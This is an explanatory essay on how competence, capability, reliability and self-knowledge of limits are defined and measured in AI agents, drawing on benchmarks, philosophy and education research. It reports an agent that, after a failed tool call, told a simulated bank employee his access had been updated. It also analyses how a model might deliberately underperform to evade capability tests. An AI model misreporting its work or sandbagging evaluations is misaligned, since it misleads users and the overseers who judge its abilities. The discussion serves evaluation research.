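# Defining and measuring competence in AI systems, and whether they know their limits

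## Competence, capability, performance and self-knowledge

A person or machine is competent at a kind of task if it reliably meets a stated standard on that task over a stated range of conditions. Schools, employers and licensing bodies have long tried to assess competence in people. Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to do the same for software that repairs programs, answers customers and drafts reports. Every such system does some tasks well and others badly, so they also need to know whether it can tell in advance which are which. A high score on a test of ability does not show whether it can.

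In psychology and workforce research, "competence" may mean a general capacity to perform well, one particular skill, or the skilled behaviour itself, and computer scientists use "capability" and "reliability" differently from paper to paper. A single case shows the distinctions better than a list of definitions, but describing it requires three technical terms. Their definitions here follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. A large language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses tools and takes actions such as editing files to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring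 method that researchers use to compare systems.

### One repair job, four questions

*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can resolve issues from real software projects. The agent receives the text of an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, and a snapshot of the project's code. It then has to produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to that code. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of this research, a patch counts as a success if it fits into the existing code and passes the associated tests, especially those that failed before the original developer's fix.

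The company might want to know whether the agent can do this job at all, whether it does it reliably, whether it did it this time, and whether it could have predicted that it would succeed or fail.

Competence, capability and performance are separate questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) illustrates this with results from several agents, each run ten times on the same 500 tasks. One agent was the model DeepSWE-preview running inside R2E-Gym, a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). On a single try, it repaired 34.4% of the bugs on average. With five tries per bug, at least one repair worked for 52.9% of the bugs, and all five worked for 15.5%. The same agent therefore appears able to do about half the work, a third of it or less than a sixth, depending on how success is counted.

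The 52.9% is evidence about capability, which is the ability to succeed at a task under suitable conditions, whether or not the system succeeds reliably in use. One working repair is good evidence of capability, unless it came from luck or a leaked answer. One failure is weak evidence against it, since the next try may succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", though what trying would mean for software is a philosophical question. Making reliability part of the definition has a practical drawback, because it leaves no word for an agent's ability to repair a bug on some tries but not others.

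Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task or an equivalent one. If an agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug on each independent try, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the stricter measure, which requires every try to succeed, for work where occasional success is of little use.

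The gap persists in stronger models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, put 18 models through 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunds and requests for access to an application, twenty times each. Claude Opus 5, the best of them on single attempts, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty. Average success and reliability can even rank two systems in opposite orders. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-6 Astra on single attempts, 65.4% to 58.3%, but it completed 128 tasks on all twenty tries where Astra completed 231. (Elsewhere in the same paper GPT-5.4's share is 30.6%, which would be about 155 tasks. The order holds either way.)

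Performance is what a system or person actually does on a given occasion. It is the only one of the four that can be observed directly. Competence, capability and self-knowledge have to be inferred from it, and a single occasion is very little evidence. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which sets agents professional tasks in real business software, had several models do the same expense-reimbursement task three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, so the first run alone would have made it look competent.

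Competence also requires meeting a standard across a range of conditions. The standard matters because an agent can be consistent without being competent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets the same full mark of 1 as an agent that always succeeds. This is reasonable for engineering, because an engineer can plan around a steady failure, but an agent that always fails is not competent. The range of conditions matters because a task rarely recurs in identical form. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, some of the 15 models they tested became much less accurate, though most coped well with deliberate faults in their tools. If an agent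 repairs a bug under one description but not under another, its success is evidence only of how it handles the first description.

General capability is the overall level that a system reaches across many different tasks, and it is usually what people mean when they call one model better than another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows the tradition of psychological testing in describing a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. But a high overall level does not reliably indicate competence at a particular job, because current systems have what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a "jagged" profile. They do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. On the office tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 32.1%, but its rate was 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance.

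### What a claim of competence has to name

The claim "This agent is competent at repairing bugs" can be checked only if it specifies the task, the standard, the conditions and the help that the agent may use.

The original SWE-bench took its tasks from popular projects written in the programming language Python, so success on it is evidence about tasks of that kind but doesn't show whether a system can do similar tasks in other languages. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting tests of AI systems, illustrates the general point with a test that may measure mathematical problem-solving rigorously but provide no evidence about creative writing.

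In the repair case, the standard is a set of tests. A company that also wants its own programmers to be able to read and maintain the patch has a higher standard, which the agent's score doesn't measure. A standard can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as faulty answer keys that mark correct solutions as failures.

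Help covers tools, time, attempts and human assistance, and its effect can be larger than the difference between one model and another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds, using the same bugs and the same tests. It repaired 63.5% of the bugs in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, so any statement of how good Devstral-2 is at repairing bugs has to name the scaffold. Extra attempts help only if someone, or some test, can pick out the one that worked, and a company with a new bug may not have such a test yet.

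For these reasons *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the record of an agent's trial include the task, software versions, budget, model, prompts, tools and "human boundary", meaning the division of work between the agent and people. A result recorded this way, such as "Devstral-2, in this scaffold, with one attempt per job, repairs 63.5% of these 500 issues to the satisfaction of these tests", is complete and checkable, but it is an average. To turn it into a claim of competence, someone must also decide how often the agent needs to succeed, which depends on how much harm a failure would do. A success rate of 63.5% might be enough for a first draft that a programmer will rewrite anyway, but it plainly wouldn't be enough for an unattended change to a payment system.

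### Local and global self-knowledge

The fourth question, whether the agent could have said beforehand how the job would go, is about self-knowledge of limits. This is how well a system's judgments about what it can do match what it can actually do, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers get these judgments by prompting the system for them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would succeed at a programming task, had them attempt the task in a separate run, and compared the predictions with the results.

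Psychologists who study metacognition, people's capacity to evaluate their own thinking, distinguish "local" confidence in a particular answer or decision from "global" estimates of one's skills and abilities (Rouault and Fleming, 2020, *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*). *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one exam answer affects her estimate of how the whole exam is going, which in turn affects her view of her academic ability. Global estimates may also influence local confidence. For a coding agent, the local question is "will you repair this bug?" and the global one is "how good are you at repairing bugs?"

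An agent can predict how many tasks it will complete without being able to predict which ones. Suppose an agent faces 100 repair jobs and will succeed at 60 of them. Its owner asks how many it will complete, and it answers 60, which is a perfect global judgment. The owner then asks about its chance of success on each job, and it answers "60%" every time. Those answers are accurate on average, but they don't help the owner decide which jobs to give the agent and which to give a person.

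Now take a second agent that will also succeed at 60. It gives a 90% chance to each of the jobs it will complete and a 70% chance to each of the 40 it will fail. The owner can sort the jobs without a single mistake by drawing a line at 80%. Yet the estimates average 82%, which is 22 points too high, and an owner who took them at face value would hand over everything. (Researchers measure the two qualities separately, under the names calibration and discrimination.)

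There is evidence that global and local self-knowledge can vary independently in people as well. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* tested memory and perception across six age groups and found that older participants were less confident in general, giving lower estimates of their overall performance both before and after the tasks. Their actual performance was no worse, and neither was their local metacognitive efficiency, a measure of how well confidence tracks being right from one trial to the next.

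### What failed attempts cost

An agent with no idea of its limits would do little harm if failure were free and visible. Often it is neither.

Barkan and colleagues designed an experiment around the first consideration. A model receives a series of offers of programming work and may accept or decline each one. It gains a dollar for a success and loses a dollar for a failure, and the experimenters chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each. Accepting every offer, declining every offer and accepting at random all break even on average. To make a profit, the model must distinguish the jobs it can do from those it can't, and doing so perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. More generally, if a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). If a failure loses nine times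 what a success gains, this threshold is 90%, and an agent that overestimates its chances by 20 percentage points will accept many jobs it should decline.

Real attempts cost money even when nothing breaks. Li and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 5's 10,140 attempts at their office tasks used about $3,206 of computing, or 32 cents each. Since a third of the attempts failed, each success cost about 48 cents. These figures exclude any damage a failure does afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes also counting the labour of recovering from failures and reviewing the agent's work, which in many offices will cost more than the computing.

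Review is the harder problem, because the person who delegates a job often can't check the result. Li and colleagues examined how failed attempts appear from outside and found that in 80.9% of them, the agent had called at least one tool for changing the records, successfully or not, and had ended the conversation normally. In one failed attempt, an employee of a simulated bank asks for a higher level of access to an internal application. The agent tries to grant it, receives an error message, and then tells the employee that it has updated his access. The records show no such change, and he would presumably find out the next time he needed the access.

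How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reviews first, with an unattended system whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful in the first role but unacceptable in the second. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that organisations should worry more about predictability than about reliability as such, since a firm that can foresee where a system will fail can keep it away from those tasks or arrange a handover to a person. This seems right, but the forecast need not come from the system. A manager with good records may predict an agent's failures better than the agent does, so self-knowledge is useful mainly on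 jobs for which no such records exist.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions about the repair job. Philosophical argument can clarify what someone commits to by claiming that an agent has an ability, and which failures count against that claim, but it can't show that a given agent will repair a given bug. Researchers in education and work have long inferred competence from small samples of performance, and their work can provide both methods for doing this and warnings about its pitfalls. Studies of self-assessment show how much people's beliefs about their abilities differ from their actual abilities, which is a useful comparison but may not hold for machines.

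Benchmarks, work samples (tests made of real or realistic pieces of the job) and repeated trials measure what an AI system does under known conditions. They provide evidence of its capability, its reliability and, if the tasks are similar enough to the job, its competence. To measure self-knowledge, experimenters ask the system to predict how well it will do before it attempts a task, or give it a chance to stop, ask or decline. An accurate prediction may be based only on how hard the task sounds, and studies of a model's internal workings can help to find out whether it is. Records of real work offer the least control over conditions, but only they cover the jobs people actually give to AI systems.

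## Philosophical arguments about when a system has an ability

A coding agent that fails to repair a bug may lack the ability, or something may have stopped it from using an ability it has. If it succeeds, it may have worked out the repair or reproduced a patch from its training data. Inferring ability from behavior is an old problem in the study of people and animals, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have applied their methods for addressing it to language models.

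The most widely used of these tools is the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives some examples. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses understands how clauses work but has run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks knowledge of the language.

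Competence in Chomsky's sense can't be observed directly, and a speaker who makes a slip of the tongue still has it. It is therefore closer to capability than to the reliable success on the job that an employer looks for. Calling it "underlying competence" makes the two less likely to be confused.

Firestone wants researchers to apply the distinction whenever they compare machines with people, as psychologists already do with infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They apparently knew that unsupported objects fall but couldn't control their hands well enough to show it. Machines and people also work under different constraints. An image classifier may have to choose from a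 fixed list of labels, while a person can describe a picture freely. A person sees sharply only at the centre of the gaze, while the machine may receive an image that is sharp all over. Firestone therefore recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

### Success without ability, failure despite it

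BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes how other researchers found that three simple rules explained much of this success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, so it would accept "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Memorisation can also inflate scores. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

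The opposite mistake is to treat a failure as proof that the ability is missing. Harding and Sharadin cite a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse after an update, but only because the scoring method mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

A comparison with people had a similar flaw. One study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in heavily nested sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

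Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount a model's successes, while taking its failures at face value. This is a poor way to find out what a system can do, although some of the caution is sensible because a buyer loses more by mistaking a shortcut for an ability than by overlooking a real ability.

### What it means for a model to try

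Harding and Sharadin offer a definition meant to prevent both mistakes. They develop it through the example of Kevin, an imaginary man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. Similarly, a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce any answer that a language model could give. So an ability requires reliable success over many cases. But Kevin might fail in a dark room without having lost his ability, so the definition has to allow for failure in some conditions. Together, these points lead to what Harding and Sharadin take to be the working assumption of most AI researchers, that a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably does it.

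They think this is still too generous. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the shabby ones happen to be the forgeries. A language model can also succeed by coincidence. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, it gives the right answer without doing the addition.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical idea, the conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the questions that make up the task, its output reliably succeeds if that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. Trying here means only that the output is directed at the task. It implies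 no will or effort, and the definition would apply equally to a system with no mind.

They propose a two-part behavioural test for it. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first part because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because its answer is likely to change with any rewording. A wrong answer can pass both parts, so the definition allows for a model that tries and fails.

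The test works better for arithmetic than for software repair. Two good patches for the same bug are rarely identical, so an evaluator who rewords a bug report has to compare how the patches behave rather than their text. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a related difficulty with translation, where almost any change to the input matters to the task.

Specifying the background conditions requires a boundary between the model and its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the trained mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. They count the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores and any filters on the output as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.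 When the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they would call the result a new model. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues make a similar point about agents, that an ability the bare model lacks may belong to the model together with its tools and memory. For example, adding steps of reasoning and checking turned failed coordination in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play.

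An evaluator who accepts the definition would proceed like this:

1. Decide what counts as success and write many questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of conditions.
3. Discard every output that is not an attempt, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Credit the model with the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the attempts that remain.

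On this account, a correct answer to a leaked question isn't evidence of an ability unless the model also answers a fresh variant correctly. A refusal doesn't count against the ability, because it isn't an attempt. Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hamper another, so Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions in which each does best.

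A company choosing an agent usually wants to know only what the agent can do in the company's own conditions. To find out, Harding and Sharadin hold fixed whatever the user can't change and test only on the kinds of input that will turn up. For example, an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised could happily employ him, although he has no general ability to detect forgeries.

### An elaborate prompt and a deliberate failure

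A model that repairs bugs only when the prompt is long and carefully tuned still has the ability to repair them on Harding and Sharadin's account, because their definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist. Worked examples in a prompt may get a model to attempt the right task, and an instruction to reason step by step may raise its chance of success when it tries, but neither does the task for the model.

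By contrast, if a prompt contains the answer, such as a line-by-line description of the required patch, copying explains the output better than repairing does. An evaluator can check this by changing the bug but not the description, since a model that is copying will still produce the old patch. Many cases fall in between. For example, a prompt that names the faulty file either helps the model do the task or does part of it, depending on how one describes the task.

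The definition also leaves out how hard the prompt was to find. When a model does much better in one scaffold than in another, as Devstral-2 did, the higher score is the better guide to its capability. A company that has to use the other scaffold should rely on the lower score.

A model may deliberately underperform, perhaps because its training has rewarded it for seeming weak in tests. If it declines every question, the evaluator has no attempts to score. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about ability when a model rarely tries, and their warning also applies when it never tries.

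A cleverer model could defeat the behavioural test by working out each sum and then adding one. Asked for 23 plus 34, it would answer 58. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so under the test they would count as sincere attempts that failed. The full definition handles this case better because it depends on the best explanation of the output, and failed addition is a poor explanation for answers that are always one too high. But a model that deliberately gave varied wrong answers to the harder questions would look much like one that couldn't answer them reliably.

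The evaluator needs to change something that affects the underperformance but not the task, such as removing any sign that the model is being tested. If the answers then become correct, the model has the ability, because it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that success after a small amount of further training is also indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

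Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to models trained on people's preferences between outputs to avoid hate speech. Such training seems mainly to change how often a model tries to produce it, since the right prompt or a little more training can undo the effect. Even if the training worked perfectly and no prompt could draw out hate speech, it might still be true that the model would produce it if it tried, yet most people would say that it no longer could. Conditional analyses of human ability face a similar known problem, which philosophers have illustrated with a person who could dance if she tried, except that trying makes her so nervous that she flails about. Harding and Sharadin are willing to adopt one repair, which requires that some action practically available to the agent would lead to the result. For a language model, they measure availability by how probable the relevant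 outputs are. On this view, a model no longer has an ability if nothing can bring it out. That seems right for a perfectly trained model, but an evaluator testing a model that may be hiding an ability has no obvious point at which to stop searching for it.

### Judging machines by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that two kinds of anthropocentric bias distort judgments of competence. The first, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the system lacks it. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it succeeds by a different method than people use.

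They trace misleading failures to several causes. The test may demand something besides the ability in question, such as an answer in an awkward format. The model may also have too little computation to work with. One experimental model had to fill in what was "too big" in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for some glow sticks. It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but correctly switched to "glow sticks" after more rounds. A competing process inside the model can also interfere. Small networks that learned to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock, developed a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training at first still spoiled their results on new problems.

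The charge of chauvinism is about discounting a system's successes because its method isn't human. A network that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has only memorised a table of sums is not, because it can't do a sum outside the table. On this view, competence depends on how far the method generalises. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often measure machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation".

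One objection is that human thought may be the only sensible yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of a system that thinks using language, and language models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point but not as a list of requirements. This is surely right for someone who wants bugs fixed. An unfamiliar method is still a reason for extra testing, because it may fail where no human programmer would have trouble.

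### Probabilities and prompted answers

A model's answers may not show what it has learned. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) propose looking instead at the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Asking tests both whether the model has learned the grammatical rule and whether it can report a judgment based on it.

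Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, using tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical one. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as the three kinds of prompt. Prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task and its wording moved further from plain word prediction. Prompted judgments of grammar improved when the model saw both sentences together instead of one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not decisive evidence that the model lacks the rule. They suggest that, if competence and performance are to be distinguished in language models, competence lies in the string probabilities and performance in the answers to prompts.

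The proposal has a narrow reach, mainly because it works only where knowledge shows up as a preference between two short strings. Comparing two such strings wouldn't show whether an agent can find a fault in a large program, and Hu and Levy regard prompting as useful for open-ended work. The six models they tested are also old, and the smallest is tiny by current standards. Their prompts contained no worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because the developer didn't give access to the probabilities, and many other commercial models have the same restriction.

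### Whether anything could refute a claim of hidden competence

If evaluators can blame a failure on the prompt, the format or a lack of computation, they may never have to admit that a model lacks an ability. No finite number of failures can disprove the claim that a model would succeed in *some* conditions, because the next prompt might work. A developer could use this argument to defend a product that has never done what its advertising promised.

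The linguist Roni Katzir, whose view Hu and Levy discuss, avoids the problem by denying that language models have hidden competence. He argues that people can recover from a slip if they get more time, but a model's output follows directly from its fixed parameters and input text, so extra time and resources don't help and its failures are failures of competence. This was a fair description of a model producing a single next word, but it fits current systems badly. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering do better on many problems, and Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model went from failure to success when allowed a longer chain of reasoning.

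Their reply to the worry is that a demand counts as auxiliary, and so excuses a failure, only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Experiments can test the first condition. The second prevents someone from claiming, for instance, that a model can add but fails at addition problems because they contain numbers.

A dispute over analogies shows how this works. Some researchers found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Others shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop and concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. The first group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Counting is a different ability from drawing analogies, so this excuse is of the right kind. It can also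 be tested, because if it is correct, models should do well on the shuffled puzzles once they can count reliably.

Removing a possible obstacle to performance can produce evidence against hidden competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone treats this as evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because Nim failed even without the most plausible obstacle.

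Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate while he is out of the room. A researcher can check whether the model's internal activity encodes where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is, then alter that encoding to see whether the model's answer changes. This evidence doesn't depend on the model passing the test. But a system can contain information without being able to use it well. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost.

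These replies defend only specific claims of hidden competence. The general claim that a model could do a task under some conditions is still impossible to refute. A claim is easy to test if it names the conditions, such as a code tool and ten minutes, or limits the prompts or further training an evaluator may try. Evaluators who worry about dangerous abilities have reason to set that limit high, but a company that needs bugs fixed has little use for an ability its own staff can't bring out.

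### Whether competence includes knowing one's limits

An electrician wires houses without a fault for years, then accepts a job at a power substation without noticing that it is beyond her. Some people would call her a competent electrician with poor judgment about herself, while others would say a competent electrician would have turned the job down.

The case for including self-knowledge in competence starts from the idea that competence covers a limited range of conditions. A foreman who assigns an electrician's jobs can keep her within her range, but if she chooses her own jobs, staying within it is part of her work, and professional codes often make it a duty. Recognising that a job is unfamiliar also seems to draw on the same understanding as doing a familiar one. Harding and Sharadin note that many philosophers think a success shows competence only when it comes from sensitivity to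 the right considerations. One could extend this to the decision to attempt a task. An agent that accepts every bug report and repairs 60% of the bugs does not take into account whether it can repair each one, so its successes depend partly on luck in which bugs it was given.

The case for separating competence from self-knowledge is that each can exist without the other. An agent that repairs 98% of bugs is very good at repairing bugs, even if it has no idea which ones it will miss. If an agent repairs none but correctly predicts every failure, it has perfect self-knowledge and no competence. Hu and Levy's results offer small-scale support, because a model's ability to make a distinction did not match its ability to report on that distinction. Van Duijn and colleagues list self-knowledge as a separate capacity, beside understanding language and modelling the world, though a textbook's classification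 is not an argument. Separate scores are also more useful in practice, because a low combined score doesn't show whether the agent needs to get better at repairing bugs or at declining the ones it can't repair.

Much of the disagreement disappears once someone states the standard. An agent whose job is to repair the bugs it is given can do so without self-knowledge, and its manager can decide which bugs to send. But if the job is to repair each bug or hand it back untouched, an agent that can't tell which bugs it can repair will fail at the job itself. It still makes sense to measure repairs and hand-backs separately, because an agent could look careful by handing back almost everything.

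## How education and workforce research defines and assesses competence

A college that trains electricians has to judge their competence from a few hours of behaviour, because it can't observe them in every house they will later wire. For decades, researchers in education and work psychology have studied how to make such judgements.

Education and workforce researchers still disagree about what competence consists of. Delamare Le Deist and Winterton (2005) compared how people used the word in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Austria, and concluded that no single definition could reconcile all the uses. Examiners looked for different things depending on which of the main definitions they used.

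### How the definitions changed

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, defined competence as an organism's capacity to interact effectively with its environment. Many psychologists of the time explained behaviour by drives such as hunger or by Freudian instincts, but neither explained well why a fed, comfortable child keeps playing with blocks. White argued that children and other animals want to affect their surroundings and become competent by acting on that wish. His definition covers all of an organism's dealings with its environment, so it is little help to an examiner deciding whether someone may wire a house.

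The Harvard psychologist David McClelland gave the word "competence" a practical use in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973). He argued that intelligence tests predict school grades mainly because they resemble schoolwork, and that neither the tests nor the grades predict much else. He had once compared the careers of eight straight-A students from a class of the late 1940s with those of eight who had barely passed. By the early 1960s he couldn't tell the two lists apart, since both contained lawyers, doctors, research scientists and teachers. Sixteen people are too few to prove much, but he also cited a study of more than 10,000 people that had produced 12,000 correlations between aptitude scores and later success at work. The number that were statistically significant was no higher than would be expected by chance.

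Where test scores did correlate with success, McClelland suspected that social class was the reason. In one review, intelligence scores correlated at .45 with proficiency in selling stocks and bonds but at −.08 with proficiency in canvassing. Most psychologists would have said that selling bonds takes more intelligence, but McClelland pointed out that it also takes the right accent, manner and family connections, and that people with these tend to score higher on the tests.

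His alternative was "criterion sampling", which means testing people on pieces of the activity itself. A driving test does this for driving. To choose police officers, examiners would follow some officers around, list what they do and test applicants on a sample of it. Applicants in Boston at the time instead had to pass a three-hour intelligence test that included words such as "lexicon". McClelland also wanted examiners to tell people openly how to improve their scores, which would ruin an indirect test. If having played the piano as a boy happened to predict success in flight training, applicants who found this out could falsely claim to have played. Someone who learns to drive in order to pass a driving test, however, has gained the skill being tested.

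McClelland admitted that he had no hard evidence that his suggestions would work better. Barrett and Depinet reviewed the research on his main claims in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (1991) and found only limited support for them.

In 2001, the psychologist Franz Weinert proposed a definition of competence that became the standard reference for German school policy. It covers the abilities and skills that people have, or can learn, for solving particular problems, together with the motivation, will and social readiness to use them successfully and responsibly in varied situations. Under this definition, an electrician who knows the safety rules but skips them when she is in a hurry lacks part of the competence. The drawback is that a poor result no longer shows whether someone was unable or unwilling to do the work. In other writing, Weinert included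 only the cognitive part.

The OECD's *The Definition and Selection of Key Competencies* (2005), a framework for extending its test-based international comparisons of school systems, similarly describes a competency as the ability to meet complex demands in a particular context by drawing on skills, attitudes and other psychological resources. One of the abilities it lists is recognising what one does not know, so its idea of competence includes at least some self-knowledge. Countries still interpret the general definition differently. *Locating the Concept of Competence in Relation to Other Concepts* reports that when a European project asked its partners what competence in school science meant, the Swiss answer was a skill combined with a subject area, while the Danish answer required a commitment to act.

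### Trait or performance

These differences stem from a dispute about whether competence lies in performance or in the person. Hoffmann (1999), in *The meanings of competency*, found that some writers use the word for the output of training, meaning competent performance, and others for the input, meaning the underlying attributes that make such performance possible.

Blömeke, Gustafsson and Shavelson (2015), in *Beyond dichotomies*, trace the two meanings to different purposes. Licensing boards and psychologists who help firms choose staff want to know who will do the work well, and it doesn't matter to them how a candidate became good at it. Educational researchers want to know what to teach, so they look for the knowledge, skills and motivation behind good work and ask which of these a course can improve.

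Observing performance alone doesn't show why a trainee failed or what would help her. Measuring only the underlying traits isn't enough either, because a trainee may have all of them and still be unable to combine them on the job.

Blömeke and colleagues propose treating competence as a continuum that runs from dispositions (a person's knowledge, abilities and motivation) to observed behaviour in a real situation. Between the two are the situation-specific skills of perceiving what is going on, interpreting it and deciding what to do. A mathematics teacher may understand fractions well and still fail to help a pupil because she doesn't notice his mistake, takes a misunderstanding for carelessness, or sees the problem but chooses a bad moment to explain it.

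Some evidence supports the middle of the continuum. In one study, what mathematics teachers had learned in training influenced how accurately they perceived classroom situations and how fast they recognised pupils' errors. In another, teachers who were better at perceiving such things had pupils who did better in mathematics. Other researchers found that trainees can improve these skills by analysing videos of lessons. The model shows where to look when a knowledgeable person performs badly, but it does not specify how the parts combine or whether people acquire them in the order of the continuum.

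The continuum also doesn't specify how good someone has to be to count as competent, though Blömeke and colleagues note that any definition of competence needs a view of how much is enough. A definition based on performance can require more than a single success. Cambridge Assessment's *What is competence?*, written for teachers and examiners, requires consistent performance across different contexts within a domain, arguing that only this supports predictions about what a person will do next.

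### From written exams to supervised work

Medicine has done more than most professions to turn these ideas into exams. In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller arranged what can be assessed into a pyramid with four levels. A student who *knows* can list the causes of chest pain. One who *knows how* can read a description of a patient and explain what she would do. One who *shows how* examines an actor playing the patient while an examiner watches. The top level, *does*, is how she treats real patients when no examiner is there. Miller called the second level "competence" and the third "performance", which has added to the confusion over both terms.

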